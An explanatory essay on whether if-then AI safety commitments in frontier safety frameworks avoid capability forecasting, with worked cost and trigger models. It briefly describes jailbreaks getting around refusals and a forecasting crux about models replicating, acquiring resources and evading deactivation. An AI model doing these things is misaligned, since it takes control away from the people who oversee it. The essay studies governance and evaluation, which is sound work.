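# Do if-then AI safety commitments avoid the need to forecast AI capabilities?

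## What an if-then commitment is and who has made one

An if-then commitment is a promise about how a developer will handle AI models more capable than today's. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay its work. AI companies have mostly made these promises voluntarily, in published documents generally called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" models are the most capable of the day). Some governments now require such documents. The promises concern rare and very large harms: an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems without human help, or speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive quickly. Advocates argue that people who disagree about when such capabilities will arrive can still agree on the commitment.

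### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in a primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He imagines a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the expertise to build one unaided, but many more could do it with a model that stood in for an expert adviser. Under the commitment, if a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Until the developer can do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

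Developers need both to prevent jailbreaks and to secure the model's weights. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Even a model that no one could jailbreak would be unsafe on a poorly secured server, because anyone who obtains the weights can undo the refusal training.

Five parts make up a commitment of this kind: a threshold, a capability test, a trigger, a set of safeguards and a delay clause.

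The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the level of capability at which a model is dangerous without the stated safeguards. He sets it at the point where a malicious person with the model's advice would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He grants that whether the commitment's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on which weapons count as catastrophic and how much risk they pose.

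A capability test estimates how close a model is to the threshold. In the ideal test, determined people without relevant training would try to make and release a real weapon using the model, some money and basic equipment, while a control group tried the same without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. They can also have a human expert play a future model over chat, see where novices need help, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. When Karnofsky wrote, testers most often used much simpler exercises, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

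Question tests are far easier than the real task, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be a useful adviser on weapons, but doing well doesn't show that it would be one. Results can also mislead testers because a model may do better with different prompting, further training or extra tools, or may pass only because it memorised similar problems.

The trigger is the test result or other observation that requires the developer to carry out the "then" part of the commitment. The developer can set the trigger below the threshold, so that the safeguards are required when the dangerous capability seems near but before it is clearly present. The distance between the trigger and the threshold is the buffer.

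Most frameworks divide the safeguards into two groups. Deployment safeguards stop users from drawing out the dangerous behaviour. For example, the developer trains the model to refuse, monitors requests, or tries to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Security safeguards stop thieves from taking the model's weights. A developer can test the deployment safeguards by having a "red team" attack them, and count them as sufficient only if the team fails.

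The last part is the delay clause, a promise to delay deployment, development or both until the safeguards work. In Karnofsky's example, this clause probably takes effect before a model reaches the threshold, because a developer that isn't allowed even to store a dangerous model has to stop when the warning signs appear.

### Origins, 2023 to 2024

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea when it was called ARC Evals. On 26 September 2023 it published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a proposal it had already been consulting several parties about. "Scaling" means pushing the capabilities of AI systems beyond what anyone has seen before. A responsible scaling policy states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue scaling.

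METR asked for five components. *Limits* are the observations that would mean further scaling is unsafe, and *protections* are the measures a developer needs to contain the risk. *Evaluation* is the set of procedures for catching early warning signs, and *response* is the readiness to pause. These four correspond closely to the parts of Karnofsky's example. The fifth, *accountability*, is not part of the if-then statement itself. It covers how outsiders can verify that a developer keeps its promise and how to prevent rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

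METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and described the policies as a first step that cautious companies could take before regulation. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, it wrote that adequate protection might need advances in basic science that could take a long and unpredictable time. A policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

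Anthropic's online version history (Anthropic, 2026) dates its first Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023, a week before METR's proposal appeared. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic set out capability levels with matching safeguards in that first version. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

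OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue to develop only those that scored high or below. OpenAI said the document described its processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks", so forecasting was an explicit part of one of the earliest frameworks.

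By mid-2024 Google DeepMind also had its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which was looser than the other two. Comparing the three, Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind would choose safeguards case by case rather than specify them for each capability level. If a model reached the trigger before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause work or take other steps, such as devising more precise tests.

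Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. In his September 2024 primer, Karnofsky treated the companies' documents, despite their different titles and terms, as versions of one form that regulators could also adopt and enforce.

### The frameworks in late 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A company can publish a framework without making a full if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google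 DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had none, and its framework covers issues such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

The three companies that started the practice have all revised their documents, Anthropic most often. By July 2026 its policy had reached a ninth version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This version has four thresholds:

- a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical or biological weapons of a known type;
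- a model that can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to design a new one;
- a model that people rely on so heavily, and that has so much access to sensitive systems, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later;
- a model that can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

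Anthropic calls its safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. Originally, each increase in capability required a stricter set of controls. Anthropic now uses the term only for the protections it maintains on existing models, such as "ASL-3". It found a list of controls fixed in advance too rigid for future models, so it now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. The February 2026 rewrite also changed the delay clause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it now commits to delay only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

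Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's thresholds. A Critical Capability Level is one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer takes no countermeasures. A Tracked Capability Level, new in this version, is a lower level at which the risk is significant but less than severe. Google also sets "alert thresholds" for the critical levels. These are triggers in the sense defined above, meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google recommends a level of security for the weights at each critical level, but it may settle on specific safeguards only when a model reaches that level, because it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need.

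OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), last updated on 15 April of that year, is the oldest of the three frameworks in its present form. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has kept two of its original four grades as thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and must have safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

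In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the higher level, Critical, in cybersecurity for Astra, a model then in development. A model meets that threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, making it the first the company had placed at that level.

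Between those two announcements, OpenAI decided that the framework was out of date. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI was still using the old levels three months later. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released on 17 November, has sections on tests for High and Critical capabilities.

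### Laws that require a framework

Company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in several places. GovAI cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as examples. The Californian and European texts let developers set the thresholds, which matters for forecasting.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. That provision does not set the thresholds. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act is a little more specific. Its signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory therefore has to describe a danger beyond its current model's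 capabilities, though that measure does not require it to estimate when a model will reach that tier.

A company may comply with the law through a different document from the one that contains its if-then commitments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and continues to describe the policy as voluntary.

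Some proposals for the whole industry also take the if-then form. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposal includes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the plan as requiring developers to have safeguards in place before each further step up in capability.

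## The argument that people who disagree about timelines can agree on a condition

Advocates have recommended if-then commitments from the start as something that people with opposite views of AI risk could accept. In its 2023 proposal, METR put "broad appeal" first among its reasons. METR meant appeal both to people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want measures such as a moratorium, and to people who think it is too early to worry and that developers need to build more advanced systems to understand the threats. It expected a good policy to halt development where testers saw dangerous capabilities and let it continue where they did not, provided the tests were accurate enough.

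In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky called an if-then commitment an "appealing compromise" between people who think a dangerous capability could emerge imminently and people who think it will take a very long time, if it ever comes. The first group can expect the commitment to require important safeguards soon, while the second can expect it to require little beyond a programme of tests.

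In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), METR's policy director, Chris Painter, said that much of the debate about AI policy depends on how quickly people expect transformative capabilities. He said if-then commitments let people "sidestep that debate" and discuss particular threats, tests and safeguards instead. He argued that people who think the dangers are far away or imaginary "shouldn't be upset", because the policy requires no intervention if they are right.

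According to this argument, the parties do not need a shared forecast of when a capability will arrive (commonly called "timelines"). They may still need other kinds of forecasts.

### Five premises

For a capability X and safeguards Y, the argument needs five premises:

1. Both sides accept that X would call for Y.
2. Testers can recognise X when it comes.
3. The developer can have Y ready in time.
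4. The commitment costs little if X never comes.
5. The parties will keep to it.

Two people can disagree about when AI models will be able to coach a novice through building a weapon and still agree that nobody should sell open access to a model that can. To agree on that, they need similar conditional risk forecasts, meaning estimates of how much harm would follow if the capability existed, with and without safeguards. Karnofsky notes that tight controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. A person who expects such controls to work could reject the commitment even if they were certain the capability would arrive next month. Painter says companies raise a similar doubt, often asking METR whether the tests measure any increase in risk beyond what a novice could already do with a search engine.

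**Testers can recognise X.** The tests must not miss the capability, or the worried side would lose its safeguards. They must also not raise constant false alarms, or the sceptics would have to accept safeguards against a danger that had not arrived. METR wrote that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoid both faults. By early 2025, Painter was finding it harder to use tests to argue that a model could not do something dangerous. METR had built AI research tasks that take human experts eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. He suggested that future triggers might have to be based on other evidence, such as incident reports.

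**Y can be ready in time.** The developer must be able to build the safeguards before the capability arrives. To check this, it needs a rate forecast, an estimate of how much capability can grow in a given period, and the safeguard's lead time, the time from the decision to build it until it works. Together these determine how large a buffer the developer must leave. Painter said that for the most dangerous capabilities, a developer might need security that can withstand attacks by a state, or good evidence that the model's aims match the developer's, and that both might still be technically impossible.

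Painter's assurance to the sceptics depends on the commitment costing little if X never comes. Yet advocates also praise if-then commitments for making companies spend money before X arrives. Painter had seen the policies lead companies to hire people and put resources into security straight away. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its ASL-3 standard in time. He also describes a hypothetical company that expects models with the dangerous capability in N years and staffs its teams to finish the safeguards by then.

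N is a date forecast. The commitment removes this forecast from the public argument about whether to sign, but the company still has to choose a number for its own planning. A low number makes preparation expensive for a sceptic, while a high one may leave the safeguards unfinished. The burden can be heavy for a small company. One person told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean stopping all other work and moving an entire team of 30 onto security.

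**The parties will keep to the commitment.** Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies, in the long run, from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Both he and METR accepted that an early commitment might contain an escape clause, which lets a developer set its commitment aside if competitors do not keep to a similar one. Under METR's version, the developer must first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive campaigning for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work is no longer safe. If a worried party expects the developer to use the clause as soon as the commitment becomes burdensome, it has little reason to accept the commitment in place of a stricter rule.

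### What each side expects to pay

To test the argument, suppose two directors of an AI company, Ada and Ben, are voting on a commitment that covers the next three years. Ada gives X a 60% chance of arriving in that time, and Ben gives it 3%. They agree on everything else. Tests cost $10 million whether or not X arrives. If it arrives, the safeguards and the delay cost another $200 million and prevent $1 billion of harm. Both count harm to the public as if it fell on the company.

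| | Ada (60%) | Ben (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the commitment | $130 million | $16 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $600 million | $30 million |
| Expected net benefit of the commitment | $470 million | $14 million |
| Expected net benefit of building the safeguards now, without tests | $400 million | −$170 million |

Both directors vote for the commitment. Ben expects to spend $16 million, mostly on tests. Ada expects to spend about eight times as much, but she also expects far more in return. Ada would also vote to build the safeguards at once, but Ben would vote against that, so he supports the commitment only because it is conditional. The condition also leaves Ada $70 million better off than building at once would, because she sees a 40% chance that the company will never need the safeguards.

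The date forecast still matters a little. Let *p* be a director's probability that X arrives, *F* the fixed cost of testing, *C* the cost of the safeguards and delay, and *B* the harm they prevent. The director gains from signing when

*p*(*B* − *C*) > *F*.

With these figures, *p* must be more than 10/800, or 1.25%, for a director to vote yes. Directors whose estimates are all above 1.25% would vote the same way, however much those estimates differ. A director who gave X a 1% chance would vote no.

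The result depends much more on the other premises. If Ben thought the safeguards would prevent only $150 million of harm, he would expect them to cost more than they saved, and he would vote no whatever he believed about dates.

Long lead times can also make disagreements about timelines matter again. Suppose the safeguards take so long to build that the company must spend $60 million of the $200 million before anyone knows whether X will arrive. Ben's expected cost rises to about $74 million, against $30 million of harm prevented, and the floor rises from 1.25% to about 8%. Ada still wants to sign but Ben no longer does, only because they disagree about the timeline.

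### Contingent contracts

Business negotiators use a similar device. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie (1999), in *Betting on the future*, described deals that fail because the parties have different expectations. Each side is too confident of its own prediction, or too suspicious of the other's motives, to compromise. Bazerman and Gillespie proposed a contingent contract, which leaves some terms open until an uncertain event has taken place. A company that ties its chief executive's pay to its share price is using one.

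Parties can sign such a contract because their forecasts differ. For example, the owner of a business may expect its sales to double while a buyer doubts it. The buyer offers a modest price now and a large bonus if sales double. The owner expects to collect the bonus and the buyer expects not to pay it, so both think the deal is good. Kray, Lind and Thompson describe a contingent agreement as a bet that builds on the negotiators' differences.

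Ada and Ben's agreement differs from a bet because Ada collects nothing from Ben if X arrives, and the company pays for the safeguards. It also doesn't depend on their disagreement, since they would vote the same way if both put the chance of X at 60%. The comparison to a bet fits better when the parties are a campaigner who wants restrictions now and a company that wants none. Each can think it got the better deal, since the campaigner trades an immediate restriction for a promise of a later one, and the company doesn't expect to have to carry out that promise.

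If-then commitments are harder to enforce than ordinary contingent contracts. If a contract depends on a share price, anyone can look up the price, and a court can order a company to pay. Under a voluntary framework, the developer usually tests its own model and decides what the results mean.

*Financial risk and the burdens of contracts* describes a company that wanted an artist to put a great deal of time into some designs and offered her a royalty on each set it sold. The offer suggested that the company feared low sales, and a royalty might have given it a reason to market the sets less than it should. The two sides settled on a fixed fee, which removed that incentive. A developer that must pay for safeguards when its own tests detect X has a similar incentive not to detect it, and its willingness to sign the commitment may mean only that it does not expect to pay.

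### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a result but not on the reasons for it. Some supporters of a law to protect endangered species think that humans have duties to animals, while others want to keep species that may be useful to medicine. They can all vote for the law without settling whether humans have such duties. Similarly, Ada votes for the commitment because she expects X to arrive, and Ben votes for it because the tests are cheap.

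Sunstein contrasted this with people who share a general principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but many of them disagree about abortion. An if-then commitment with a vague threshold can become this second kind of agreement. Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed on strict safeguards for any model that gives a novice a "substantial chance" of building a weapon. A new model does very well on biology questions, but nobody has run a laboratory study with real novices. The agreement left out Ada's and Ben's reasons for signing, but those reasons now affect how they apply it. Ada, who signed because she expected this, is inclined to say that the model has met the condition, while Ben is inclined to wait for better evidence.

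A commitment that specifies a test and a score leaves less room for this, but both sides then have to agree beforehand that the test is a fair measure of the danger.

### Evidence that the two camps share a test

If the argument is right, sceptics and worriers should respond to some of the same evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such evidence in an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists skilled at prediction, and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued with one another online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

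Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that sceptics and concerned participants barely converged. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

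The participants also proposed cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and most of these would have an answer by 2030. The best one for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude from capability tests, by the end of 2030, that the most advanced models could devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%, if it happened, and the median concerned participant's would fall from 25% to about 23% if it did not.

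Both camps would take the same test result seriously, but it would do little to bring their beliefs together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the median pair, the two estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the expected gap after learning the result was 21.48 points, about 5% smaller. The gap would shrink if testers found nothing, but if they found the capabilities it would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all.

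Both people can accept an if-then commitment despite that gap if they still support the same response. One of the sceptics saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were far too high. The project measured beliefs about catastrophe, not support for a rule, so it is hard to say how many other sceptics would agree.

The participants may not even have had the same result in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who expects AI to be dangerous might picture a model resisting powerful governments' attempts to turn it off, while someone who doesn't might picture one that only technically meets the criteria. For example, one sceptic said of the replication question that a model might have all three abilities in a very weak form.

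The project's results also suggest that dates are only part of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, but also about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether an advanced AI could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A commitment lets the parties set aside the question of dates, but the other disagreements bear directly on whether X calls for Y.

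Two teams with very different expectations of AI progress later agreed on a conditional claim. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In the same month Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The teams' joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the magazine Asterisk that November. It uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland's median forecasts for its arrival ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs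 for at least another 50 years. Both teams nevertheless agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

They also agreed on policies. Both teams wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training. They wanted governments to build up their technical expertise and watch for rapid capability gains that a company was keeping secret. Neither team wanted current AI systems to control critical systems autonomously.

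This is good evidence that people with very different timelines can agree on policy. It is weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because most of these measures are unconditional and the statement sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. The two teams' short-term forecasts were also close. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. All five writers thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The teams had not yet had to agree on what to do while one thought the danger had arrived and the other did not.

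People who disagree about timelines might well also disagree about whether a condition has been met, because they interpret test results differently. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks of AI research skill as important evidence of how close AI is to automating that research. Kapoor and Narayanan think such benchmarks measure real work poorly, so even a superhuman score would not show that a model could replace the people who do it. Experts at a July 2025 workshop on automating AI research also began from different assumptions about how that research works. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that new data might not be enough to resolve their disagreement.

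### People who want to stop now

METR hoped that its proposal would appeal to people who wanted a moratorium, but some readers objected that METR would seem to be offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate one. METR edited the text in response on 26 October 2023, a month after publication. It explained that it had not meant this, at least where an immediate pause could be global and reliable, and that its staff held a range of views on pausing.

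Critics complain that the compromise is between advocates of commitments and people who are less worried, while people who are more worried have to give up what they want. Under a conditional policy, a developer may continue until a test shows danger, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop. Someone who thinks that the tests will fail, or that adequate safeguards are decades away, already rejects one of the five premises. Critics also fear that governments will adopt a weak policy when they might have accepted a stronger one.

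Ada could come to agree with them. If she decides that the tests have only a 50% chance of catching X in time, the commitment is worth $230 million to her, while building the safeguards at once is still worth $400 million. She prefers the commitment only if she puts that chance at 85% or more.

Even at 50%, the commitment is worth more to her than no policy, and advocates base their reply on this. They argue that an immediate pause has too little support to succeed, while a conditional pause can also attract people who think the danger is distant or small. Accepting one set of conditions for a pause does not rule out adding others. Once many people accept that developers must be ready to pause, they can make the conditions stricter. This reply is reasonable if the commitment leads to stronger rules, but not if governments and companies treat it as sufficient. Karnofsky concedes part of the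 objection, writing that the framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

The *AI 2027* team has since asked for more than the measures in the joint statement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the team wanted a deal between all major world powers to avoid a race to superintelligence. Larsen wanted its development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The case for such a deal depends on how fast AI would otherwise advance. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology has much less reason to support it, so the two camps would still have to argue about timelines.

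## How early a trigger must be set: a worked model

Ada and Ben could vote for the same commitment while disagreeing about when X would arrive, but their company would still have to choose a trigger. If the safeguards take 18 months to build, a test result showing that a model already has the dangerous capability comes 18 months too late. The company has to start building the safeguards at an earlier sign, and it needs forecasts to decide how much earlier.

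### Four kinds of forecast

Parties can write a commitment without forecasting a date, but they may still need to forecast the rate of growth, the lead time of the safeguards and the conditional risk.

Two people can agree on how fast capabilities will improve over the next two years but disagree about whether that pace will last, so one may expect the threshold to be reached in 2029 and the other in 2060. Lead time is hardest to forecast for safeguards that nobody has built before.

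The parties need a conditional risk forecast to set the threshold. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, so they give regulators a useful proxy for risk. But someone still has to judge which capabilities would be dangerous enough to warrant a threshold.

### Deriving the trigger

Suppose a single scale measures how capable a model is, and a model becomes dangerous without safeguards at a score of *C*. The developer's best model gains *g* points a month. The developer starts a round of tests every *T* months and needs *E* months to run and interpret them. The safeguards take *L* months to build. The trigger, *K*, is the score at which the developer starts to build them.

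In the worst case, a model scores just below *K* in one round of tests, so the developer does nothing and carries on improving it. When the next round starts, *T* months later, capability has risen to *K* + *gT*. It keeps rising while the testers work, and stands at *K* + *g*(*T* + *E*) when the results arrive. Only then does the developer start on the safeguards. By the time they work, capability has reached *K* + *g*(*T* + *E* + *L*). The safeguards are ready in time only if this is no higher than *C*, so

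*K* ≤ *C* − *g*(*T* + *E* + *L*).

Tests can also understate what a model can do. If a score can be as much as *m* points too low, the developer must lower the trigger by another *m* points.

That margin may need to be large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a cybersecurity benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. They argue that tests can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. If they are right, no value of *m* is certain to be enough.

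Outside reviewers may also interpret the evidence differently from the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

Using the formula requires a forecast over a limited period, though not a specific date. A developer that chooses *K* judges that a model scoring below *K* cannot reach the threshold within *T* + *E* + *L* months. If that period is two years, Ada and Ben have to agree on whether X could arrive in the next two years, but not on whether it will arrive in 2029 or 2060. They also need a high estimate of growth, since a trigger based on the median estimate would leave the safeguards late about half the time.

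### The same rule in inventory control

A shop manager who has to decide when to reorder faces the same problem. Stock runs down, deliveries take time, and the manager may count the shelves only every week or two. Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, gives the standard rules. A manager who watches the stock continuously should reorder when it falls to the expected demand over the delivery time, plus a safety stock. Under "periodic review", in which the manager counts every *r* days, the stock must also cover demand until the next count. With a delivery time of *L* days and an average demand of *μ* a day, the required level is

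(*r* + *L*)*μ* + safety stock.

The shop's reorder point becomes the trigger formula for an AI developer if the remaining stock is the distance between the developer's best model and the threshold, demand is *g*, the time between counts is *T*, and the delivery time is *E* + *L*. The manager in Willems's periodic model places an order at every count, while a developer builds a safeguard once. But a manager who orders only when a count falls below a set level also needs that level to cover demand over the time between counts plus the delivery time.

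The manager still has to forecast demand and delivery times, but not the day the shelf will be empty. NC State's teaching material on periodic review describes safety stock as a cushion against uncertainty in both forecasts.

The cushion can be small for an ordinary product. Willems's example is a factory that makes 200 plastic bottles a day, orders its plastic every 10 working days and waits 5 days for delivery. It needs enough plastic for 3,000 bottles to cover those 15 days, and a safety stock for only about 85 more gives it a 98% chance of not running out. The cushion is this small because Willems assumes that average demand is known and stable, and that each day's demand varies independently, so busy and quiet days partly cancel out.

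If average demand doubled, the factory would need plastic for 6,000 bottles, and the extra 85 would be almost useless. Most of the uncertainty about AI progress is of this kind, because people disagree about the average itself. A developer also passes each threshold only once, so it can't learn from repetition the way a factory can from dozens of orders a year.

### The numbers on a capability index

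The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, can serve as the scale. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models.

This example uses an illustrative threshold of 200, test interval of 6 months, testing time of 1 month and lead time of 18 months. The index does not measure danger, and nobody has shown that an AI model becomes dangerous at 200 or at any other score.

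Growth of 14 points a year is about 1.17 points a month, or 29 points over 6 + 1 + 18 = 25 months, so the trigger must be at or below 171. A margin for measurement error would lower it slightly. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points either side of its score of 162, and a margin that size would lower the trigger to 168.

Epoch AI projects from its trend that a leading model released in early November 2026 will score between 164 and 174 (90% range). A trigger of 171 lies inside that range, so a developer with these figures should be starting on its safeguards about now. At this pace, however, getting from the middle of the range to the threshold would take more than two years.

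If growth doubles to 28 points a year, capability rises by 58 points in 25 months and the trigger falls to 142. OpenAI's o1 scored 143 in December 2024, so the developer would have had to start about two years ago. If Ada expects growth to double and Ben expects it to stay the same, their triggers will be 29 points apart, even if they agree on everything else in the formula.

Epoch AI found that annual growth in the top score on this index has already nearly doubled once, from about 8 points before April 2024 to about 15 points afterwards. It warns that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

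It may now be happening again at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

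If these multiples applied to the 14 points a year, the trigger could be anywhere from 168 down to 115. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126, so a developer that took the highest estimate seriously would conclude that it should have started before that release.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is itself a growth rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic could meet the first condition with a rate forecast alone.

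### What a pause changes

So far the developer has gone on improving its models while it builds the safeguards. Suppose instead that it will certainly stop when a test result reaches the trigger, and will not start again until the safeguards work. Capability no longer grows during the lead time, so *L* drops out of the formula:

*K* ≤ *C* − *g*(*T* + *E*).

Only 7 months of growth remain, or about 8 points, so the trigger moves up from 171 to 192, or to 184 if growth doubles. In exchange, the developer accepts a delay of up to 18 months. The delay could be nearer 12 months if the model had only just reached 192 when the tests began, since the developer could use the remaining 6 months of growth before stopping.

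| Growth compared with 14 points a year | Trigger if work continues | Trigger with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 171 | 192 |
| 1.1 times | 168 | 191 |
| 1.4 times | 159 | 189 |
| 2 times | 142 | 184 |
| 2.9 times | 115 | 176 |

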